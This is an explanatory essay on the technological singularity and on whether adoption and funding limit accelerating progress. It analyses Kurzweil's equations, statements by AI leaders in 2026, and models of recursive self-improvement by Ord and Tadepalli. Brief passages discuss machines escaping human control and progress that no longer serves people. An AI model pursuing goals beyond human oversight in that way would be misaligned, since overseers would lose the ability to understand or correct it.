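# Accelerating Returns and the Singularity: Can Innovation Outrun Human Adoption and Funding?

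## What it would mean for innovation to outrun people

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present-day humans to follow. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. One objection is economic. New technology costs money, and the people who fund it expect a return, which they get only if the technology comes into regular use. If that is right, innovation cannot run far ahead of the people who buy and use it, because it would run out of money first.

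The dispute became more urgent in 2026, when leaders of the major AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said publicly that the singularity had begun or was close. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "singularity", a word that has had several meanings since the 1950s. Under some of those meanings, a singularity could happen without leaving anyone behind.

### Kinds of growth

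Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, though people use the term loosely for anything fast. A quantity x with growth rate r increases at rx per unit of time and never becomes infinite. In double exponential growth, r itself rises exponentially, so x soon becomes extremely large, but it is still finite at every point in time.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level already reached. In the simplest case, a quantity x grows at a rate of ax², where a is a constant, and becomes infinite at a calculable date. Mathematicians call this a singularity (called a "mathematical singularity" below, to distinguish it from the historical one). An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. A single technology's performance usually follows an S-curve, and so does its adoption, meaning the number of people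 or organisations that use it regularly.

All four columns below start from 1.

| Period | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | infinite | 7.8 |

The exponential column doubles once in every period. The double exponential column doubles once in the first period, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The hyperbolic column trails all the others for four periods, then overtakes them before the end of the fifth. The S-curve and the exponential are hard to distinguish from the first period alone, which is a persistent problem for anyone forecasting from a short run of data.

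### What "singularity" has meant

The earliest use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress comes from a second-hand account. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The term suggests a breakdown of prediction, though that probably reads too much into a remark from a conversation.

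The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good's argument covers who would invent the later machines, but not who would pay for them or use them.

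The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's idea of a runaway and called it the singularity. He noted that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by testing possibilities in their heads. He argued that minds greater than ours would outpace us in a similar way. Vinge thought such minds could emerge through several routes, including computer networks, biological enhancement and close links between people and computers. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

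Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which we would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He accepted that ordinary innovation could outpace people's capacity to use it, but he refused to call that a singularity. In his sketch of how the singularity could fail to happen, hardware improvement would follow an S-curve and level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. The result would be a golden age that was also an end of progress.

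Kurzweil (2001) starts from long-run trends in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He thinks people misjudge the future because they expect it to be much like the present, as their forebears did. He expected the twenty-first century to bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which appears in The Kurzweil Library, he adds that growth rates will stay mathematically finite but become so steep that they look vertical. His singularity is therefore not a mathematical singularity. He also wrote that technology was nearing the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But a pure exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes.

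Kurzweil's version also differs over who gets left behind. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he describes a future period in which change irreversibly alters human existence and people combine their brain power with that of machines. In this account, only people who remain unaided fall behind, because the rest have become part of the technology that is accelerating.

### Three senses of "outrun"

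These authors disagree partly because innovation can outrun people in different ways, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Inventions may pile up unused because laboratories and companies produce more than anybody can learn, buy or fit into their work. This is Vinge's glut, which we will call *unused invention*.

People may keep buying and using new technology while they lose their understanding of it or their control over where it leads. We can call this *lost understanding*. It can happen even when adoption is very rapid, and rapid adoption may make it worse.

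Or there may be *progress without people*, which continues with no human users or payers because machines design, make and use things for purposes that don't involve people. Good's scenario goes only part of the way, because machines replace human designers but human customers might remain. Vinge went further, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

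The worry about keeping up with technology is much older than the worry about superhuman machines, and it does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material technology and the adjustment of laws, customs and institutions to it. In one of his examples, American factories filled with dangerous machinery decades before the states passed laws to compensate injured workers. The factories were in full use throughout the lag, so this is a case of lost control rather than unused invention. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) shifted the focus from institutions to individuals, describing the stress and disorientation of people who go through too much change in too short a time.

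### The adoption-and-funding objection

Set out as premises, the economic objection runs as follows.

1. Each step of technological progress costs resources.
2. Those who supply the resources expect a return.
3. The return depends on people using the result.
4. Use takes time, and that time cannot shrink below some floor.

Therefore the pace of progress has an upper limit, which people set.

The suppliers in the second premise are customers, investors, firms and governments, all called funders here. A government may want security or prestige where an investor wants profit, but on this argument each gets what it wants only when the technology is put to practical use. The floor in the fourth premise stands for everything that takes calendar time, such as learning a tool, testing it, signing contracts, reorganising an office around it or changing a law.

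In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that most inventors fail, even when their inventions work, because the market's enabling forces are not in place at the right time. He began studying technology trends to get his own timing right.

Suppose funders will pay for a new step only after the last one has earned its return, that this takes at least two years, and that no step can more than double what technology can do. Then a decade holds at most five steps, and capability can grow by at most a factor of 32, the bottom figure in the exponential column above. To follow the double exponential column instead, the fifth step would have to multiply capability by 65,536 in the same two years. A minimum adoption time limits how often steps can happen but not how far each one advances technology, so a defender of the objection has to add some limit on the size of a step to rule out the steeper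 kinds of growth.

If the objection is sound, progress cannot happen without people, and unused inventions cannot build up for long because they earn nothing. The objection does not apply to lost understanding, since many people pay for things they do not understand.

### The statements of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Semafor that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". At Stanford the same week, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he tied that era to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as versatile as a human mind. He expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and said it would probably have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times faster. Axios' *DeepMind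 CEO* (2026) reported his view that society has only a few years left to prepare.

Hassabis mostly uses the term to name a period. When he does speak of progress outrunning people, he means that it is outrunning their understanding. He said at Stanford that this is already happening, and that any regulation written two years earlier would already be ancient history. He also said he was astonished that economists ask where AI shows up in GDP. They are asking whether the invention is going unused, and his reply, that they should start planning for ten Industrial Revolutions, assumes that it will be used.

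Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in remarks quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC, not Altman, defined the term there as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He argued that wonders become routine, that people adapt to almost anything, and that the curve of progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is smooth throughout. In this account, innovation doesn't outrun people in any of the three senses. Altman also uses a version of the funding premises for the opposite purpose, saying that the economic value AI creates has started a self-reinforcing build-out of the infrastructure to run it. He comes closest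 to describing progress without people when he imagines robots that operate the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out a problem with the gradual version. If the transformation can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, each new capability can be taken as another sign that it has arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told him that a real singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that neither had happened. Jackson's test is close to progress without people, so he and Altman were not really contradicting each other.

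By December Altman's emphasis had changed. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", an odd step back from saying it was already in it. He now wanted governments to limit how far machine intelligence may exceed that of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, would go well for people. His concern was lost understanding, though eighteen months earlier he had expected living through the singularity to feel manageable. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.

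Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much "that it is hard for humans to keep up", and argues that 2026 supplied convincing evidence that it has begun. Clark quotes Vinge, and some of his evidence is the kind Vinge asked for: AI systems supplied core insights in solving long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. His definition is also closest to lost understanding, since he expects the change to feel "confusing and disorienting". But he spent most of the lecture on how humanity can share the benefits, which requires people to receive them. *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments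 to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (EconoTimes, 2026) discusses his lecture alongside a note in which IMF staff wrote that infrastructure and adoption would shape the economic gains.

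## Kurzweil's law and the place of spending in it

In his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil attributes accelerating growth to rising spending as well as to better tools making better tools. His equations yield an ordinary exponential if spending stays level, and growth becomes faster than that only because he assumes that spending rises.

### The argument of the 2001 essay

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, driven by the same positive feedback. In computing, for example, engineers use computer-aided design to develop faster computers. He adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so its rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially.

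No single method can sustain exponential growth. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors, for example, once the transistors are a few atoms wide. Each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. When the curve flattens, inventors turn to a new method that starts another S-curve higher up, and the S-curves joined end to end look like one long exponential.

His main evidence is the speed of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, in calculations per second per $1,000. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the fifth. On a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the 49 machines form a curve that bends upwards. He calculated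 that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

Four successful handovers from one computing paradigm to the next do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he accepted that nobody should extend an exponential trend without checking that new paradigms are available to support it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still described the transistor's successors as future technologies.

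Critics objected more generally that exponential trends run out of resources, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until food and space run short. Kurzweil answered that an evolutionary process draws on two resources with no near limit: the growing stock of tools and the variety in its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He did not list money, although it has its own symbol in his equations.

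### Doubling the rate of progress

In 2001 Kurzweil thought that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 years, and by the same reasoning he forecast 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Kurzweil (2020) repeated both figures in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of older essays.

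A steady doubling every decade does not produce them. If progress starts at one year's worth per year, the total after T years is

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1),

or about 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1). This reaches 100 after 30 years rather than 25, and after a century it comes to about 14,800. To get 25 and 20,000, the doubling itself has to speed up. Kurzweil says in a parenthesis that it does, so he has not simply miscalculated. But it means that his best-known numbers depend on the second feedback, the one that needs a growing supply of resources.

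Kurzweil's figures also don't all fit one curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected the next 20 years' worth of progress to take 14 years, and the 20 after that to take seven. Steady doubling would deliver them in about 12.5 and 6.6 years, so his 2005 forecast was a little slower than steady doubling, whereas his 2001 forecast was faster. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this series soon becomes absurd if it continues. Periods of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on add up to 28 years, which would put infinite progress in 2028, but only if each period is half the last. With steady doubling, the third period takes 4.5 years and the fourth 3.4, and total progress stays finite at every date.

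A bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year's worth of progress, so nobody could measure whether there had been 15,000 years' worth or 20,000. Kurzweil's claims about computing are easier to check.

### The equations

His model has three quantities that change over time. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computing. He assumes that computing power per unit of cost is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by power per unit of cost:

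V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kNW, where k combines the two constants. Suppose W starts at 1. If N stays at 1, then W = e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. If spending grows exponentially, with N = e^(gt), the solution is

W = exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

where exp[x] means e to the power x. This is a double exponential.

Kurzweil printed a different solution in 2001. He raised a constant to a multiple of t, raised the result to another multiple of t, and called this a double exponential. But successive exponents multiply, so his expression reduces to C^(t²), where C is a constant. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, which is what the equation gives when spending rises linearly from zero. He printed a genuine double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

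The growth rate of W is kN, so the number of times W doubles over any period depends only on how much money funders spend in that period, and each doubling costs the same amount.

Take a case in which W doubles every two years at the initial level of spending. Each doubling then costs two years of spending at that level, whenever the money arrives. After 20 years, four spending plans give these results:

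| Spending plan | Total spent, in years at the initial level | Doublings of W | Growth in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level throughout | 20 | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| Doubles over ten years, then stays level | 34.4 | 17.2 | about 152,000-fold |
| Rises by a tenth of the initial level every year | 40 | 20 | about 1.05 million-fold |
| Doubles every ten years | 43.3 | 21.6 | about 3.3 million-fold |

The last two rows are still close after 20 years but differ by a factor of about 8,000 after 30, so the mistake in the 2001 solution matters for long forecasts.

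Funders who freeze their budget after year ten end up with about a twentieth of what continued growth would have given them. W still doubles every year because they froze the budget at twice its initial level. Progress would stop only if the budget were zero.

Kurzweil's equations give mixed support to the economic objection. In them, all the growth beyond a plain exponential comes from increased funding. But even a level budget brings a thousandfold gain every 20 years, which may be too fast for many people to follow. The equations also have no term for adoption, so funding in the model continues whether or not anyone uses the results.

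Kurzweil assumes the growth of N without deriving it. He says that spending follows cost-effectiveness, but his equation makes it depend only on time. If spending rose in proportion to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW², which gives hyperbolic growth and so a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he considers equations of this kind and rejects them, partly because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy.

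To produce Kurzweil's double exponential, funders would have to respond much more weakly, adding a fixed amount to their annual spending each time W doubled. In the worked example, that amount is about 14% of the initial budget. Investors may well behave roughly this way, but Kurzweil offers no evidence that they do.

The appendix also derives a double exponential in a second way, without spending. Kurzweil argues that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the network's size. He adds a matching term to the growth of knowledge, giving dW/dt = W + W ln W. This has the same form as the spending equation, with k set to 1 and 1 + ln W in place of N. He doesn't explain why a body of knowledge should behave like a network of users.

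### The fitted curve and later data

Kurzweil also fitted a formula directly to his twentieth-century machines. In it, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

This gives 0.00001 for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000, and about 10¹⁷ for 2026, when the figure doubles every 10 to 11 months.

Kurzweil's later figures fall well short of his formula. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. The formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. He now puts the doubling time at about 16 months. If that pace has held, and if the formula was right for 2005, $1,000 buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2026. The formula's figure for 2026 is 40 times as high, and its figures passed this level in 2021.

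It is harder to say whether Kurzweil got the absolute level wrong, because he changed what he was counting. For 2000 onwards, he assumed operations on the connections of a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. The formula has no jump in 2000, so it is unclear where this saving comes in. For 2023, the formula gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000. The scale on his 2024 chart of the best machines stops at a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 10¹⁵ per $1,000, so the machines on it are at least ten times below the formula's figure. Dividing that figure by 100 gives 10¹⁴, which is within the chart's range. The gain since 2005 is a fairer test because its start and end dates both come after the change in counting.

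Kurzweil's data also no longer show acceleration. In 2001 he stressed that his 49 machines did not fall on a straight line. In 2024 he describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. The definition of the law in his introduction has changed to match. He writes that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, and he leaves out the second feedback, in which growing resources raise the growth rate.

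The formula was hard to reconcile with the equations from the start. The equations make the growth rate proportional to spending, and the formula has that rate rising 3.4-fold per century, so spending should have risen roughly twofold between 1945 and 2005. But by Kurzweil's own account, the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of annual revenue. The price of a doubling must therefore have risen enormously, and funders had to increase their spending much faster than the equations suggest to get the acceleration he observed.

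Kurzweil notes that corporate investment in AI reached $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier, yet the doubling time he reports is longer than in 2001. The comparison is rough, since only part of that money went into making computers cheaper. Still, his model would lead us to expect a shorter doubling time.

Despite all this, he still expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges cannot tell a machine from a person in a written conversation, by 2029, and the singularity to arrive around 2045. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the later date from his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He predicts that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he estimates is the capacity of all living human brains together. He also assumes that the world will be spending a trillion dollars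 a year on computing by 2030. At that level of spending, the computers bought in one year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts notes that it is unclear why the singularity should begin at a billion times the capacity of all human brains, when Kurzweil expects one year's new machines to match all human brains in the early 2030s. His arithmetic also depends on the old price-performance curve. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy only about 500 times the capacity of all human brains. Reaching a billion times would take two million times the annual spending. Extra money can make up for a small shortfall in price-performance, but not for one this large.

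Kurzweil's forecasts for AI could still be right, because better algorithms can improve AI even when computing gets cheaper more slowly than he expected. He notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and 2050s when he was writing early drafts. It reached his own date of 2029 by May 2022, and later moved to as early as 2026. AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, even though hardware had not followed the accelerating curve that was supposed to make such systems possible.

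### Why buyers keep paying

Kurzweil expects funding to continue because of competition. He calls the development of more intelligent technology an "economic imperative" and thinks stopping it would require an end to capitalism and every kind of economic competition. As evidence of growing support, he cites high-tech venture capital, which rose from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. Those were the years of the dot-com boom, and in the same essay he argued that share prices ought to triple once investors understood exponential growth.

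Kurzweil has a better example from one of his companies, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which sold speech-recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version was worth more to customers than the last, and sales rose. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and it could not give away the version before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality. A few companies that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business.

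This fits the economic objection quite well. Customers paid for each step, and companies that lost their customers disappeared. It also shows why no company in such a market can safely stop improving its product. But competition explains only why each company keeps spending, not how total spending can keep growing, since companies may spend heavily just to keep the same customers.

By Kurzweil's figures, the price of speech recognition software fell from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000. Sellers would need 100 times as many sales to earn the same revenue, and about 280 times as many for revenue to double every ten years. So when prices fall like this, exponential growth in spending requires very rapid adoption, which the equations assume.

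The same figures also support Kurzweil's side. Over those 15 years the software's vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, while the training it needed from each new user fell from three hours to five minutes. Better technology can be quicker to adopt, so the floor in the objection's fourth premise may not be fixed. But the figures don't show how far it can fall, because training the software is a small part of bringing it into an office, and other products may not become easier to use in the same way.

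### Kurzweil's answer on keeping up

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that "unenhanced humans" will not be able to keep up, and he writes in the 2001 essay that progress will "literally get out of our control". He accepts that innovation will outrun human understanding, one of the three senses of "outrun", at least for anyone who stays unenhanced.

Kurzweil rejects the objection that the acceleration must end because it would become too fast for humans to follow. He argues that the shift from biological to nonbiological intelligence will allow it to continue. He imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. They would use some of that time to make themselves even more intelligent. At a million times today's speed, an hour would bring a century of progress.

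Growth stays finite even then, so in his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which blocks the view from outside although nothing there is infinite. He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere but says its effect on the world changes. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, it interested a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more lives. In this example, at least, the same growth rate mattered more because more people were using the technology.

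The story of the 1,000 scientists accounts for the inventors but not the customers. If inventors live through a century in an hour, somebody has to buy and use a century's worth of new products, or the inventors need another source of money. Kurzweil could answer that the customers will be enhanced too, but the first buyers of any enhancement will be unenhanced people, who need the usual amount of time to decide, pay and get used to it.

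Those who decline it don't lose everything in Kurzweil's account. He expects superhuman intelligences to appear to them as "devoted servants", but adds that serving them will take up only a trivial part of what those intelligences do. The rest looks a lot like progress without people, though he would reject that description because he regards the future machines as human even when they are not biological. So part of his disagreement with his critics is about who counts as a person, which data on adoption or investment will not settle.

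In his latest book, Kurzweil writes that technology already produces results beyond human understanding for some tasks, but he is confident that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". He expects AI to match people by 2029, and the technology to connect the brain's upper layers to computers in the cloud to arrive during the 2030s. On those dates, most people would have to keep up with human-level machines for some years before they could buy the enhancement.

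## What mathematical models say about delays, bottlenecks and limits on finance

Kurzweil's equations treat progress as continuous, with no gap between making a tool and using it to make the next one. Real improvements come in steps, and each step takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how this affects recursive self-improvement.

### Step times and step sizes

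Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. If the nth step takes a time Tₙ and adds a gain ΔAₙ to capability, he proves that capability reaches a mathematical singularity if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For progress to grow without limit in a finite period, the step times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many steps fit into that period. The gains must also add up to infinity, because otherwise progress could continue forever without passing a fixed ceiling. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

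If successive steps take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Capability could become infinite by then even if the steps raise it by only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Only finitely many of them fit into any given number of years, about 12,400 in the first ten, so capability stays finite however much each step adds.

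Most models of runaway growth leave out the condition on step times because they use calculus, which treats steps as infinitely short from the start. If capability grows at a rate proportional to its own square, calculus gives a mathematical singularity, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Under the same rule with steps of fixed length, capability grows as a double exponential and stays finite at every date.

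Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but such quick loops soon stop producing gains if nothing else changes. This is an engineering judgement, not a measurement. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

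### A minimum time for adoption

Ord's theorem is easy to extend to customers and investors, though he does not do so himself. If each step has to earn money before anyone pays for the next, the generation time includes the time people need to buy the product, learn to use it and benefit from it.

If the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps finish within two years. If funders and users need at least three months per step, the first three steps still take 12, 6 and 3 months, but the pace then settles at four steps a year and there is no finite end date. If each step doubles capability, capability still grows sixteenfold a year at that pace, and about 65,000-fold over the first five years.

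The three-month figure is invented. Here is what other floors would allow once the pace has settled:

| Minimum time per step | Yearly growth if each step doubles capability | Yearly growth if each step adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,096-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Three months | 16-fold | 46% |
| One year | 2-fold | 10% |
| Two years | 41% | 4.9% |

A floor rules out a mathematical singularity in every row, but the steps can still get bigger. If capability starts at 1 and each quarterly step adds the square of the current level, capability reaches 1,806 after a year and about 10 trillion after 18 months.

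So the economic objection rules out the mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil never predicted, but it doesn't rule out change that is too fast to follow. Ord makes a similar point about AI research. Even if AI only made that research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, which he thinks could be dangerous.

### When steps overlap

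Companies rarely wait for one product to finish spreading before they start on the next. If users need three months to adopt each product but a new one comes out every month, they adopt twelve a year, instead of the four they would adopt if each release waited for the last to spread. Adoption time then no longer directly limits the number of products adopted each year.

It can still limit growth if today's work depends on money from products that people have already adopted. Ord gives an equation that suits this case, although he had research loops in mind:

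dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

Here the pace of improvement depends on what capability was a time T earlier. If T is fixed, there is again no singularity. With a three-month delay, for example, past capability has already set the pace for the next three months, so capability can rise by only a finite amount in that period, and the same holds for each period after it. But the delay slows growth less than one might expect. Capability that would grow sixteenfold a year with no delay still grows about sixfold a year with a three-month delay.

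To get a singularity despite the adoption time, funders would have to stop waiting for returns. In the halving series, if users need three months to adopt each finished step, they have adopted three steps by the end of the second year. By then, funders would have had to pay for infinitely many more steps from the returns on those three, or from savings and loans. Investors do pay in advance, sometimes for years, so the speed limit depends on both the adoption time and how far ahead of their returns funders are willing to spend.

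### Diminishing returns to research

Steps may get harder as well as slower. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article in MIT Technology Review, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that science runs into a "complexity brake", because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance. They thought that building software as intelligent as people would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding was not growing exponentially.

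Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the genetic instructions for the brain fit into about 50 million bytes after compression, so its design must be simpler than it looks. He also cited a benchmark problem that better algorithms had sped up 43,000-fold over 15 years, compared with only 1,000-fold from faster processors.

The point about the genome is weak, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. But Allen's premise has held up worse, because engineers without a detailed theory of human thought have built AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems. The brake may still apply to understanding while capability advances without it, which would be a case of lost understanding.

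Progress may not slow down even if research has diminishing returns, because AI can also increase the amount of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. He finds that this requires two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. It also has to get more research out of each chip, or the same chips must be spread over more and more tasks.

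Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, defines a "return" for each kind of improvement. The efficiency return is how many times research output per chip doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability return is how many times the ceiling set by the remaining human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in research. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

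At an efficiency return of exactly 1, each doubling of total research also doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. Once AI does nearly all the research, and if efficiency is the tighter constraint, Tadepalli's estimates imply the following:

| Efficiency return | Time for each doubling of total research, compared with the one before | If the first doubling takes a year |
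|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low end of his 95% interval) | 46% longer | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1.07 (central estimate) | 5% shorter | Infinite after about 21 years |
| 2.52 (high end) | 65% shorter | Infinite after about 18 months |

These end dates assume continuous progress. Doublings can come faster because each step achieves more, even if the steps get no shorter. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, then by Ord's theorem there are no end dates, but progress still accelerates.

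The estimates use real but rough data. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers at AI companies, which have grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI. He combines four estimates of efficiency gains. The most relevant one uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, and implies a gain of about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Another implies a gain of only about 9% a year, which on its own would make the return about 0.1.

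Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes skilled people. The evaluation group METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert it into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He also takes the spread of task lengths from 96 test tasks, which may not resemble research at an AI company. He estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

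Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He says this figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

In Kurzweil's equations, faster-than-exponential growth needs rising spending. In Tadepalli's model, a company above both thresholds could keep accelerating with the chips and staff it already has, so funders could not slow it down just by refusing to pay for more. However, the model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If each round of research needs more experiments, it also needs more money.

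The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the thresholds can be met for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the claim of a sustained intelligence explosion is extraordinary and that its defenders have not given it enough support. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and studies show research productivity falling in many fields. He also expects some parts of the process to resist improvement and hold back the rest. Computing needs energy and materials, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess and Go.

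Tadepalli's model already includes the falling productivity of research, and in this model AI can outpace that fall if both returns are high enough. Thorstad's argument therefore holds only if the returns are below 1, at least eventually, and the measurements are too noisy to show whether they are.

Thorstad's point about linear gains depends partly on the scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Taking the logarithm does not create or remove a mathematical singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time. Thorstad is still right that nobody can infer an explosion from a short run of data. Ord shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future path, which no finite set of measurements can reveal.

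### Weak links

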